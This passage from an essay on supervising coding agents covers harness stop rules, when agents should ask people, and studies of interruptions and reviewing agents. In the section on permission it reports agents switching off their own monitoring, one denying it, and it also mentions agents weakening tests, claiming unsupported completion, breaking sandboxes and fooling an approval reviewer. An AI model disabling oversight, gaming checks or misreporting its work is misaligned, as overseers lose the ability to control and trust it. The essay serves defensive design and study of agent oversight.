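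That comparison uses only one run of each setup, and the second run cost over 20 times as much and began with a much more detailed plan. At first, the evaluator found real faults but dismissed them as minor and approved the work. Its grading became reasonable only after several rounds of changes to its instructions. When Anthropic switched to a stronger model, one evaluation at the end was enough, and the evaluator was an unnecessary expense for tasks the model could already do reliably.

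OpenAI built a monitor that reads an agent's whole run as it develops and can pause it and alert the user. It is meant to catch actions such as breaking out of a sandbox, which hidden tests and an evaluation of the finished product will not reveal. In replays of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The monitor's first version interrupted people too often, and OpenAI has been adjusting it since.

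A team can test its safeguards by planting an opportunity to cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds shortcuts to programming tasks so that a program can detect with certainty when an agent takes one. In the billing project, the developer could leave a file of expected answers where the agent has no reason to look, and set the harness to end any run in which the agent opens it.

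### A stop rule for the CSV export

The harness applies the rule below, which combines these conditions for the billing export. The comments mark each threshold as measured, derived from other numbers, or chosen by judgement.

```
BEFORE THE RUN
  approved   = last commit a person approved
  files      = export code, new tests, billing routes,
               invoice page                              # judgement
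  old_tests  = tests that run at `approved`              # measured
  sample     = last month's invoices, with the number
               of items and the total in cents           # measured

AFTER EVERY TURN, IN THIS ORDER
  1. if the agent changed, deleted or skipped an old test:
         END, discard the work, tell the developer       # limit 0: judgement
  2. if the system refused the same action 2 times:      # judgement
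         END, tell the developer
  3. if the agent edited a file outside `files`:
         undo the edit; END the 2nd time                 # judgement
  4. if the same test failed with the same message
     3 times, or 5 test runs brought no new low
     in failing tests:                                   # both judgement
         END, hand over the best version
  5. if the agent says it has finished:
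         in a clean copy, run old_tests, the new tests
         and two hidden checks on `sample`:
             rows in the file = number of items          # measured
             sum of the rows  = total, to the cent       # measured
         if all pass:    END, send the file to finance
         if any fails:   return the error message;
                         END the 2nd time                # judgement
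  6. if changed lines since `approved` > 200             # measured
     or running time > 32 minutes                        # derived
     or tokens > 500,000:                                # judgement
         allow one turn to tidy up and summarise, then END
```

The check for tampering comes first because an agent that has deleted a failing test would otherwise pass the completion check. The 32-minute limit is the best interval calculated earlier for a bookkeeper's five-minute check, based on 5.3 human-hours of work at 6 minutes per human-hour. The export should take 24 minutes and about 120 lines, so a run that goes as expected ends at step 5. The 200-line limit comes from the Cisco study of code reviews, which is weak evidence but better than none. The thresholds chosen by judgement are starting values. A team can log which rule ended each run and whether the developer agreed, then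 loosen the rules that mostly interrupt good work.

The hidden check on rows works only if someone in finance has already said that each item needs its own row, so a successful run ends by sending the file to finance before the merge.

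## When an agent should ask a person

The hidden check on rows works only because somebody has already asked finance a question, which the agent could have asked before writing any code. But an agent that asks about every doubt is as tiring as one that needs approval for every command, so it should ask only when the question is worth the interruption.

### The expected cost of a wrong guess

Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, worked out a rule for this in the late 1990s at Microsoft Research. His test case was LookOut, a program that read a user's email and helped to schedule meetings. For each message, it estimated the chance p that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar with the details filled in. The value of each option is

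expected value = p × value if the user wants the action + (1 − p) × value if the user doesn't

and the program picks the option with the highest value. Acting wins when p is high and doing nothing wins when p is low. Asking usually wins in between, because a needless question annoys people less than an unwanted action.

A coding agent in the middle of a task often can't do nothing, so it must either act on its best guess or ask. Let q be the chance that the guess is wrong, L the loss that an answer would avoid, and C the cost of asking. Acting loses q × L on average, while asking costs C whatever the answer turns out to be. The agent should therefore ask when

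q × L > C

Suppose the billing agent can't tell whether the file should have one row per invoice or one per item, and its best guess has a 30% chance of being wrong. Answering a question about it takes somebody five minutes. If nobody looks at the file until the month's accounts are closed, a wrong guess takes up 368 minutes of people's time, the figure from the earlier breakdown of a late fix. The expected loss is 110 minutes, so the agent should ask, and it should still ask if the chance of error were only 2%. But if a bookkeeper is going to open a sample file as soon as the export works, a wrong guess takes up about 10 minutes and the expected loss is 3, so the agent should build the export and show it. The agent may therefore need only one of the two, a question or an early checkpoint.

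Now suppose the agent is tidying up the production database, which holds the live data, and finds a table that no code in the project seems to use. It is 99% sure that deleting the table is safe. If it is wrong, people will need 100 hours to reconstruct the records. The expected loss is 1% of 6,000 minutes, or 60 minutes, so it should ask. The agent could justify skipping the question only if the chance of error were below one in 1,200. Nobody can show that an agent's judgement is that reliable, so in practice it should ask every time.

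The agent could also make the deletion less dangerous by first saving a copy and confirming that it can restore the table from it. A mistake might then take 30 minutes to fix, and the expected loss would fall to 0.3. Horvitz similarly recommends that a system do less, but do it correctly, when it is unsure. When LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the user the whole week.

### What a question costs

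The five minutes are an assumption, and the actual time lost depends on what the person is doing. Horvitz measured how long people looked at a message before opening the calendar, and LookOut used those measurements to time its offers, waiting longer after long messages. A coding agent can similarly save minor questions for the next checkpoint, when the developer will be reading about the task anyway.

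Time the agent spends waiting for an answer also adds to C. If the developer is away for three hours and a minute of the agent's time is worth a tenth of a minute of the developer's, an idle agent adds 18 minutes. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can search for the answer, continue with work that doesn't depend on it, or ask. Searching first often makes sense because the answer may already be in the project's tests or issue history. Once the agent has run out of independent work, the number of failed searches determines whether it should search again or ask. When the agent has more independent work, it can be better to ask sooner, presumably because the agent can stay busy while it waits. But asking sooner also increases the demand on the person, who may have several agents waiting for answers.

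Finally, L includes only the loss that an answer would prevent. If the developer doesn't know what finance wants and has a 60% chance of answering correctly, asking the developer is worth only 60% as much as asking someone certain to be right. The agent should ask the bookkeeper instead.

### Applying the rule to different triggers

The same comparison gives different results for different escalation triggers.

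| Trigger | Example in the billing project | What the agent should do |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Unclear intent | One row per invoice or one per item | Ask, unless someone will soon see a sample |
| Conflicting requirements | The request covers all invoices, but a project rule excludes closed accounts | Search for the newer decision, then ask |
| Irreversible action | Writing to the real accounts, emailing customers | Ask every time |
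| Missing permission | The sandbox blocks the accounting system | Ask, however harmless the action seems |
| Widening scope | The agent notices a rounding error in unrelated tax code | Fix it, ask, or only report it |
| Low confidence | The import format is new to the agent | Test first, and ask if tests can't settle the matter |

Conflicting requirements are usually worth asking about. If both readings are equally likely, q is 50%, and a five-minute question saves time on average when a wrong choice would waste more than ten minutes.

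Widening scope is the case closest to LookOut, because the agent can leave the tax code alone. Suppose a fix the developer wants saves 30 minutes, an unwanted one takes 60 minutes to review and undo, and a question takes 5. If p is the chance that the developer wants the fix, asking saves 30p − 5 minutes on average, acting saves 30p − 60(1 − p), and doing nothing saves zero. The agent should leave the code alone if p is below 17%, ask if it is between 17% and 92%, and make the fix only if it is above 92%. Since mentioning the error in its final report takes almost no time, the agent should rarely need to interrupt anyone.

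The formula works less well for permission. A person who withholds access to the accounting system may have reasons the agent can't see, such as an audit in progress, so the agent has no sound basis for estimating q.

### When Claude Code stops and when people interrupt it

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) is the largest study of how often agents stop in real use. It covers interactive Claude Code sessions and, separately, nearly a million tool calls that customers' own programs made through Anthropic's API. In the study, a "turn" is a whole run, from the moment Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

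The median run length was about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the longest runs grew. The 99.9th percentile, which only one run in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Because the growth was smooth across model releases, Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. That is plausible, but runs may also have been short because people had small tasks.

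As people gained experience with Claude, they more often let it work without manual approval, but they also interrupted it more. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in over 40%. The share of runs that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9% with experience. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which would need more correction under any style of supervision.

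Claude sorted samples of 500,000 stops and 500,000 interruptions by reason. The table lists only the most common reasons, so the shares don't add up to 100%.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
| :-- | --: | :-- | --: |
| To let the user choose an approach | 35% | To correct Claude or tell it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other data for a diagnosis | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
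| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change requirements | 5% |

People most often interrupted Claude to give it details or corrections, which accounted for about a third of interruptions. Claude might have learned some of these earlier by asking. People seldom interrupted because they had changed their minds. If they interrupt 5% to 9% of runs and 5% of those interruptions change the requirements, then fewer than one run in 200 is interrupted for that reason. The median run lasts 45 seconds, which leaves little time for requirements to change.

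On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and its questions outnumbered people's interruptions. This suggests it has some sense of when it is unsure. But the study didn't measure whether Claude's questions were necessary or came at the right moments, and features such as plan mode may have prompted some of them.

Only 0.8% of the tool calls made through the API appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. Requiring an agent to ask before every irreversible action would therefore be practical, since it would ask only about once in 125 actions. Still, if irreversible actions were spread randomly, a run of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one. They probably cluster in certain jobs, though, and only about half of the calls came from software engineering.

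The study also covers only one company's models over a few months, when Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default. That default has since changed. Claude made the classifications, and privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying sessions. Claude often recorded human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimate that 73% of tool calls had a person in the loop as an upper bound. The data also don't distinguish real actions from tests, so some of the actions classified as irreversible may have been simulated.

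### Objections after half of all prompts

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) studied a public collection of almost 18,000 sessions, the same one that Zhang and colleagues searched for misbehaviour. The sessions come from open-source developers who chose to publish their logs. The researchers looked at the Claude Code sessions separately to compare them with Anthropic's results.

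| Event | Share of turns |
| :-- | --: |
| Claude asks for clarification | about 3% |
| The user interrupts | 4.5% |
| The user objects after Claude has finished | 45.7% |

People interrupted or objected in 50.2% of turns. An objection can be a correction, a rejection or a report that something doesn't work. This category is much broader than the breakdowns Tang and colleagues counted, and a language model did the labelling. Many objections concern ordinary bugs that no question would have prevented. But if a question could have prevented one objection in ten, Claude would have needed to ask more than twice as often as it did.

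In this collection, people interrupted more often than Claude asked, the opposite of what Anthropic found. Baumann and colleagues call the difference surprising but don't explain it. The two studies may count clarifying questions differently, and developers who publish their sessions may not be typical users.

An agent can also avoid some objections by learning from earlier ones. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) replayed 89 recorded sessions with a simulated user. In some replays they told the agent to avoid the actions the real user had objected to, and in others to repeat them. The agent that avoided them did better on 52 tasks and worse on 23, judged by how many goals it met and how many messages the user had to send. A team can therefore avoid some questions by writing its recurring corrections into the project's standing instructions, as long as the agent follows them.

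### Whether agents notice that something is missing

*Asking What Matters* (2026) cites studies from 2024 and 2025 that identified ambiguity and missing information as leading causes of agents' failures. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice such gaps. The researchers removed or obscured three to five essential pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. The resulting gaps were missing values, ambiguous instructions and contradictions. Agents could ask a simulated person, who answered only if the question addressed one of the gaps. The table shows the results for the 150 software tasks, counting a task as solved if one of three attempts succeeded.

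| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that addressed a gap |
| :-- | --: | --: | --: | --: |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67% | 2% | 24% | 57% |

The drop is so steep partly because agents had to resolve every gap to pass a task. An agent with a 35% chance of noticing each of four gaps notices all four only 1.5% of the time. Trinh and colleagues also removed any gap that an agent could fill by guessing, whereas many guesses in everyday work turn out to be right. A more informative result is that the agents missed about two-thirds of the gaps or more, while roughly half of the questions they asked, and three-quarters of Claude's, yielded nothing useful.

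These models are from early 2026, and newer ones may do better. Trinh and colleagues also showed that models can be trained to ask better questions. They rewarded a smaller model for asking about real gaps and avoiding irrelevant questions. Its questions improved and it solved more tasks, including in the domain it hadn't trained on.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents gain from being told to ask questions. Its 100 tasks came from real jobs on the freelance platform Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request, could question a simulated client without limit, and then had to write the software without further help. A task counted as solved only if the software passed every acceptance test.

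| Model | No questions | Questions allowed | Complete requirements from the start |
| :-- | --: | --: | --: |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions closed 62% of the gap between Luna's results with no information and with complete information, and 52% of the gap for GLM-5.3 Flash. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models tested with questions, solved 67% of the tasks. Real clients would be less helpful than the simulated one, which had access to all the requirements and a second model checking its answers. The agents also had instructions to clarify details such as inputs and outputs, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have asked unprompted.

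Agents didn't always understand the answers they got. In a separate test, Li and colleagues asked the agents to explain the requirements, and the agents got 3% to 6% of them wrong even though the client had fully disclosed them. When an agent explained a requirement correctly, its code passed the matching tests about 86% to 91% of the time, compared with 34% to 68% when its explanation was wrong. Asking an agent to restate the requirements before it starts is therefore a check that takes little effort. Anyone from finance who read "one row per invoice" in that restatement would notice the mistake.

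In the real Upwork conversations that *SWE-Clar* draws on, 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation, which supports a round of questions before the work begins. But many gaps become visible only during the work. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude the database tasks without access to the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. Contradictions were the least affected, since they are often visible in the request itself. So a developer should ask the agent for questions along with its plan, but leave it free to raise new ones after it has read the code. Claude Code's auto mode discourages such questions.

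### Confidence is a poor reason not to ask

The rule needs a value for q, and an overconfident agent will underestimate the expected loss if it bases that value on its own confidence. Suppose the billing agent is 99% sure of its row layout, but guesses it makes with that much confidence are right only 70% of the time. By its own estimate, the expected loss from an error found after the accounts close is 1% of 368 minutes, or 3.7 minutes, which is less than the time lost by asking a question, but the true expected loss is 30% of 368 minutes, or 110 minutes.

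*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) analyses the same problem for a weaker model that can hand its task to a stronger one. The weaker model estimates its chance of success from signals of uncertainty in its own output, and hands over the task when doing so has the higher expected value. In simulations, the method worked only when these estimates matched the true success rates. It is still unclear whether current models' signals are accurate enough, and the agents that Trinh and colleagues tested give little reason for optimism. Some held wrong beliefs with full confidence, while others recognised that they were uncertain and made the error anyway.

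An agent can compare several solutions instead of asking the model how sure it is. If five attempts at the export produce different files, the request may be unclear. But *CONTRA* (2026) points out that coding errors can also cause such differences, even when the requirements are clear. Its method looks for questions whose answers would change what the program does, and it chose better questions than the other methods tested for all four agents in the experiments. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) proposes a similar test, in which the agent constructs a case that plausible readings of the request would treat differently. For the billing export, an invoice with two items is enough, because it produces one row under one reading and two under the other. The agent can show both versions to the bookkeeper, who doesn't need to know any code to answer.

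This method works only for interpretations the agent has thought of. If the agent never considers that finance might want separate items, all five attempts will agree. Low confidence and disagreement between attempts are still good reasons to ask, but high confidence shouldn't stop the agent from asking when another trigger calls for it, especially if the possible loss is large.

### Letting a second agent answer

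OpenAI's Auto-review is a second agent that answers Codex's requests to leave the sandbox. It considers what the user asked for, the environment, the security policy and the likely effect of the action. It is separate from Codex because an agent trained to finish a task tends to treat an approval requirement as an obstacle. Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026).

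One illustration uses 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. Without auto-review, each of the other 720 would have interrupted somebody. Auto-review approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, so only three questions reached a person. A person who gets so few questions is much less likely to develop approval fatigue.

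Auto-review blocks some safe actions and allows some unsafe ones. It refused 0.9% of requests that users had approved, although some of those users may have approved without reading. In tests with artificial cases, it missed 9.7% of overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. It missed only 0.7% of attacks in which hidden instructions tried to make the agent run malicious code or leak data. Testers also found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that it doesn't guarantee security. An agent that deliberately hid its intentions could write a request that looks harmless.

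Under the expected-loss rule, a question should still go to a person if the expected loss after the reviewing agent's check is greater than the time lost by asking. If the reviewing agent catches about 90% of bad actions, the expected loss from those it approves is about a tenth of what it was. For most routine requests, that is far less than the time lost to an interruption. For the production table, it falls from 60 minutes to about 6, which is still more than the five minutes a question takes. The case for asking a person would be much stronger if nobody could reconstruct the records.

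### Why permission needs a rule outside the agent

In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its own agents weakened the systems that monitor them. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that an agent making a repair on October 3 switched off automatic alerts to the security team. Someone had earlier told it not to send messages while it searched the company's Slack chat history, and it took this as a reason to silence the alerts. In the other case, which OpenAI discovered on October 6, an agent moving a program to a new setup removed the program's monitoring to match a reference version, then told the user it hadn't. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) identifies the models as GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software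 with monitoring switched off.

OpenAI did not rate the two cases among its most severe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026). The company has no satisfying explanation for them and says they could be harmless over-persistence. Whatever the cause, ABC News reports that both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards and interpreted a routine instruction as permission to weaken them. An agent that believes it has permission sees almost no chance of acting wrongly, so it would never ask under the expected-loss rule.

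Better models reduce this risk but don't remove it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorised scope more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol, and was flagged about half as often for serious misbehaviour in a simulation with over 54,000 coding tasks. Yet Astra was the model that removed the monitoring and denied doing so. Instructions in the conversation are also a weak safeguard. OpenAI found that its models retained them less well during long runs, and it had to train a model specifically to improve retention.

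Monitoring can't replace approval for irreversible actions. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* explains that its monitor runs alongside the agent, so an action may be complete before the monitor raises a concern, and stopping the agent then doesn't undo it. The harness therefore has to stop the agent for approval before it takes an irreversible action.

The harness can do this without estimating anything. It keeps a list of protected actions, such as changing permissions or monitoring settings, deleting production data, and sending anything to customers, and requires a person to approve each one regardless of what the agent has concluded. The agent must not be able to edit the list, and the approval should apply only to the exact action the person saw. In the billing project, the harness can keep the password for the accounting system and use it only after a bookkeeper has approved the file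 the agent wants to import. An agent that misreads an instruction as permission then can't write to the accounts without the bookkeeper's approval.

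## Where agents differ from human teams

Most software teams review work on a schedule. Developers talk every day, show new features to users every few weeks, and release new versions often. Some of the reasons for this schedule depend on how fast people work, what they remember and how often they talk to each other, so it may not suit a team that uses coding agents.

### Sprints and daily meetings

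Scrum, a widely used way of organising development, divides work into periods called sprints. *The Scrum Guide* (Schwaber and Sutherland, 2020) limits a sprint to one month, and many teams choose two weeks. The team plans the sprint at the start, often splitting the work into items of a day or less. The developers meet for 15 minutes every working day to check progress and adjust the plan. At the end of the sprint, the team shows the result to the people it is for, then meets again to discuss how to work better.

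The Scrum Guide allows up to eight hours for planning a one-month sprint, four for reviewing the product, and three for discussing working methods. Together with 21 daily meetings of 15 minutes, these can take about 20 hours, or 12% of a developer's month. Schwaber and Sutherland, who created Scrum, argue that the goal of a long sprint may go out of date while complexity and risk grow, and that a short sprint limits how much effort a team can lose. The guide contains no measurements of Scrum's effects.

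### Whether shorter cycles help people

MacCormack, Kemerer and colleagues (2003), in *Trade-offs between Productivity and Quality in Selecting Software Development Practices*, surveyed the managers of 29 projects at Hewlett-Packard. The median project had nine people and lasted 14 months. Projects that showed customers a prototype early had fewer defects and higher productivity. In the researchers' statistical model, showing customers a typical application when 20% of its functions worked, rather than 40%, lowered the defects they later reported from 35.6 to 26.0 a month per million new lines of code. It also raised output from 18.1 to 26.5 lines per person per day, which is 46% more, although the paper prints 35%.

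The number of cycles in a project seems to have mattered much less than how soon customers first saw something. Using smaller cycles was weakly linked to fewer defects and not linked to productivity, and the link to defects disappeared once the model included other practices. Projects with design reviews had 55% fewer defects. Code reviews had no significant link with either measure, perhaps because tests caught the same bugs before customers could report them. These are correlations from a small sample, and the better-run projects may have used several good practices at once.

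More frequent releases also don't always get fixes to users sooner. In 2011 Firefox moved from a major release every 12 to 18 months to one every six weeks. *The Impact of Rapid Release Cycles on the Integration Delay*, by da Costa, McIntosh and colleagues, compared 72,114 issue reports from the two periods to measure the effect.

| Median number of days | Long cycle | Six-week cycle |
| :-- | --: | --: |
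| Assigning an issue to a developer | 18 | 11 |
| Fixing it | 9 | 6 |
| Waiting for the fix to reach users | 54 | 104 |

Developers worked slightly faster, but the finished fixes waited almost twice as long. (The paper's abstract gives the extra wait as 57 days, which doesn't match these medians.) One reason is that the old system also had 104 minor releases, which delivered many fixes between the major ones. With minor releases included, the median release cycle was 40 days before the change and 42 after it, so the study hardly compares long gaps with short ones. Each version also went through several testing stages under the new system. But the wait became more predictable, and da Costa and colleagues conclude that the benefits of rapid releases are stability and feedback from users. Agents could easily repeat this pattern. An agent might build an export in 40 minutes, but finance can't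 use it during the week it waits for approval.

The evidence for small batches of work comes mostly from surveys. A report by DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, recommends small changes because they are easier to review and less risky to release, and considers them even more important when AI tools produce large changes (reported in InfoQ, 2026). Google's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) says that AI amplifies an organisation's existing strengths and weaknesses. If that is right, a team that already reviews code slowly will mostly see its review queue grow when it adopts AI.

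### A day's work in 48 minutes

Because an agent works faster than a person, it can do more unreviewed work within the same monthly or daily limit. At the pace assumed in the earlier worked example, 6 minutes for each hour of human work, an agent finishes a developer's month of work in about 17 hours. If it ran through every working hour of a one-month sprint, it would do ten months of a developer's work before anyone reviewed the product.

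Such limits make more sense as amounts of work. A one-day Scrum work item is about eight human-hours, which the agent would complete in 48 minutes. Eight human-hours is close to the 9.8 that the checkpoint formula gave. The formula's inputs were assumptions, so the agreement may be a coincidence, but it suggests that a developer could review an agent after each item that would have taken a person a day. A goal is also much less likely to go out of date during a 48-minute run than during a month-long sprint.

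### Giving an agent the work in stages

The other argument for short sprints is that they limit wasted effort. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, come closest to testing whether short cycles help agents too. They wrote 61 tasks for 34 existing software projects and gave them to 12 models. Each task had two to eight stages, and every stage added requirements that the code had to keep meeting until the end. The agents received each task in three ways.

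| How the agent received the task | All 12 models | GPT-6 Astra |
| :-- | --: | --: |
| All requirements at once | 40.3% | 59.0% |
| One stage at a time | 51.6% | 68.9% |
| One stage at a time, with reports of failures | 64.1% | 72.1% |

The percentages are the share of tasks in which the final software met every requirement and broke nothing that worked before. Agents did better when they learned the requirements gradually, even though an agent with the full list could plan for all of them from the start. This is better evidence for staged work than the human studies, because the same models attempted the same tasks under each condition.

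However, part of the gain may come from information that a real user would have to gather themselves. Before each new request, a program tested the software and asked only for behaviour that was still missing. The staged agents also got several chances to work on the code, while the others got one. Reporting failures raised the number of tokens per run by 47%.

Agents can redo work quickly but often do it badly. After failing a stage's tests and receiving a failure report, agents got everything right within two more attempts only 15.4% of the time. In 20.9% of the cases where they fixed the requirement in question, another requirement was still unmet. And 11.4% of requirements that had worked at one stage failed when retested later. Feng and colleagues did not have human developers attempt the tasks, so people might have similar trouble.

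A bad attempt is much easier to discard when it came from an agent than when a colleague spent two weeks on it, so restarting from the last approved commit may work better than repeatedly asking for patches. This is an inference, because the experiment didn't compare the two options.

### What colleagues tell each other between reviews

A human team gets guidance throughout a two-week sprint. Schwaber and Sutherland note that, besides the daily meeting, developers often meet during the day to adjust their plans. A developer may hear over lunch that finance books licences and support separately, and fix the error in the export before anyone formally reviews it. An agent misses that conversation unless somebody passes it on. Comparing a two-week sprint with an agent's long run therefore exaggerates how independently people work. This too is an inference, since none of the studies of human teams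 counted such conversations.

When a person stays with the agent, messages can replace some of this contact. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) argues for more realistic tests because real coding sessions often start from a brief, incomplete or vague instruction and take several rounds with the user. A typical session in Anthropic's study of 400,000 Claude Code sessions had about four prompts. In an unattended run, a colleague's message arrives while the agent is already working, and two experiments tested how well agents cope with that.

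*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with 165 tasks on websites such as an online shop and a map. Each task began with a faulty request, which a later message fixed by supplying a missing detail (an addition), correcting a mistake (a revision) or withdrawing an unnecessary condition (a retraction). The message arrived once the agent had taken 60% as many steps as it took in a separate run on the faulty request alone.

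Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest of the six models, completed 55% of the tasks with an addition, while the other five completed between 23% and 44%. Opus completed slightly over half of the tasks with a revision. Agents that never received the revision almost always failed, but those that never received a retraction often succeeded anyway. Opus completed 42% of the tasks when three messages arrived one after another and 5% when none of them arrived.

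These results show that agents can use a late message, but not how much the delay hurts, because the comparison was with agents that never got the information. The added detail rarely did harm. For each model, at most five of the 165 tasks succeeded without it and failed with it. More often, the agent acknowledged the message but kept relying on earlier work. In one task comparing walking and driving times, the agent learned midway that the trip began at a different place, but it left the old starting point in the map's form and reported the wrong times.

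In the second experiment, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) interrupted models while they were writing out long chains of reasoning to solve maths and programming problems (*Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*). The researchers altered each maths problem, let the model start, and then inserted a correction that restored the original. For programming problems, they changed or withheld details and supplied the right ones later. The corrections arrived between 10% and 90% of the way through the model's usual reasoning.

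Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late. In the cases the researchers analysed, where the correction came at the 30% mark, about 80% of the resulting errors came from what they call self-doubt, in which the model treats the correction as doubtful and continues with the old problem. When the researchers followed the correction with a short passage in the model's voice, stating that it had verified that the update came from the user, the loss in accuracy disappeared on the two easier sets of maths problems and shrank on competition maths and programming. With that passage, absorbing the correction usually took fewer tokens than starting again.

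Asking for a faster answer could also reduce accuracy. On harder problems, some models stopped reasoning almost immediately, and accuracy fell by up to 30%. A developer who is tired of waiting may therefore do better to let the agent finish or to stop it altogether.

Neither experiment tested a long coding project. The web tasks allowed about 30 model calls, and the reasoning problems involved no project files or tools. The main models are at least about a year old. Wu and colleagues could interrupt only models whose internal reasoning they could access, which excluded the strongest commercial ones. Claude Code avoids the most awkward moment for an interruption by waiting until the current tool calls finish before passing on a correction.

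### How newer models handle a change

In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on real software projects with models from 2025 and 2026. They let an agent work for a while, saved its exact state, and continued from there twice, once undisturbed and once with a relevant change, such as to a colleague's code, a requirement or the agent's permissions. They did this at nine points in each of 120 scenarios. All 17 systems did worse after a change.

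| System | Success without a change | Success after a change |
| :-- | --: | --: |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 25% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 54% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 13% |

Success depended heavily on the type of change. When a user had edited the code, Fable succeeded both with and without the change in 61% of cases. When a hidden requirement emerged, the case most like a message from finance asking for one row per item, Fable did so in only 16% and GPT-6 Astra in 15%, while 13 of the 17 systems never succeeded in both continuations. Changes later in the schedule also hurt the leading models more than early ones did. Astra's rate of success in both continuations was 20 percentage points lower for changes in the last three positions than for those in the first three.

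The scoring explains part of the drop. An agent had to complete the task, preserve everybody else's valid work and, in some scenarios, recheck current information before finishing. Requiring agents to preserve others' work is clearly reasonable. In one case, the agent deleted a function that a colleague had just added, and all 39 of the original tests still passed. The rechecking requirement is stricter than many developers would be. In another case, the original tests passed, but the agent failed partly because it hadn't consulted a source again after its last edit. No system succeeded in both continuations when the change involved tools and permissions or outdated evidence. Since systems of such different ability all scored zero, those scores may reflect the scoring rules as well as the systems' skill.

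GPT-6 Astra completed 69% of Feng and colleagues' tasks, where new requirements arrived between runs, and 25% of a different set of tasks, where something changed during a run. The tasks and scoring differ too much for a direct comparison, but the contrast supports the rule Scrum teams already follow of making no change during a sprint that would endanger its goal. The rule is easy to follow when runs last less than an hour.

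Huang and colleagues also tried to help five of the weaker systems continue after a change by telling the agent about it, letting it refresh its view of the project, and deleting the earlier conversation. Together these steps raised success in both continuations by 6 to 9 percentage points, but it stayed below 18%. Deleting the earlier conversation helped most in four of the five systems. Allowing more tokens helped a little at first and hardly at all beyond four million. So after a change of plan, starting a new session with a rewritten request is probably better than adding a correction to a long conversation.

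### Memory, progress reports and shared mistakes

Starting a fresh session discards the old conversation, including the reasons for earlier decisions. A developer who spent an hour last month discussing credit notes with finance will remember it when a related task comes up. An agent in a new session has access to that discussion only if somebody recorded it in the project's instructions, the code or another file the agent reads. We can only infer that this causes additional errors, but it is another reason to keep the standing instructions up to date and record why the team made each decision.

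Daily meetings also depend on developers describing their progress accurately, and agents are poor at this. Feng and colleagues examined every failed run and found that in 75.3% of them, the agent either hadn't tested what the user would do or had tested a substitute, such as an internal function that worked while the live service still behaved the old way. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on building and improving other agents. There was normally a gap between what the coding agents demonstrated and what they delivered, and some claimed without support that they had finished.

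People misjudge progress as well. Of the 25 Firefox developers who answered a survey by da Costa and colleagues, 14 thought about 90% of fixes reached users in the next possible release. In an earlier analysis, the same researchers found that 98% of fixes missed at least one release under the six-week cycle. The developers may have counted only releases that a fix could still have joined after testing, but the gap is very large. Daily meetings let colleagues learn whose estimates to trust, though no study here measured how much this helps.

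The last difference is that a second agent is probably a less independent check than a second developer. A second developer often catches an error because they have different experience and would have written the code differently, whereas a second copy of the same model has the same training and so probably makes many of the same mistakes. The studies here don't test copies of one model directly, but results from different models suggest how large the problem could be. In the experiment with staged requests, four models each completed 43 of the 61 tasks. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of tasks that all four failed would have been less than one, but the actual number was ten.

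Some of those ten tasks may have been hard for anyone, so the overlap doesn't prove that the models share blind spots, but it does show that agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, the four models together completed eight more tasks than any one alone, so a different model is probably a better reviewer than another copy of the model that wrote the code.

### What the person brings to a review

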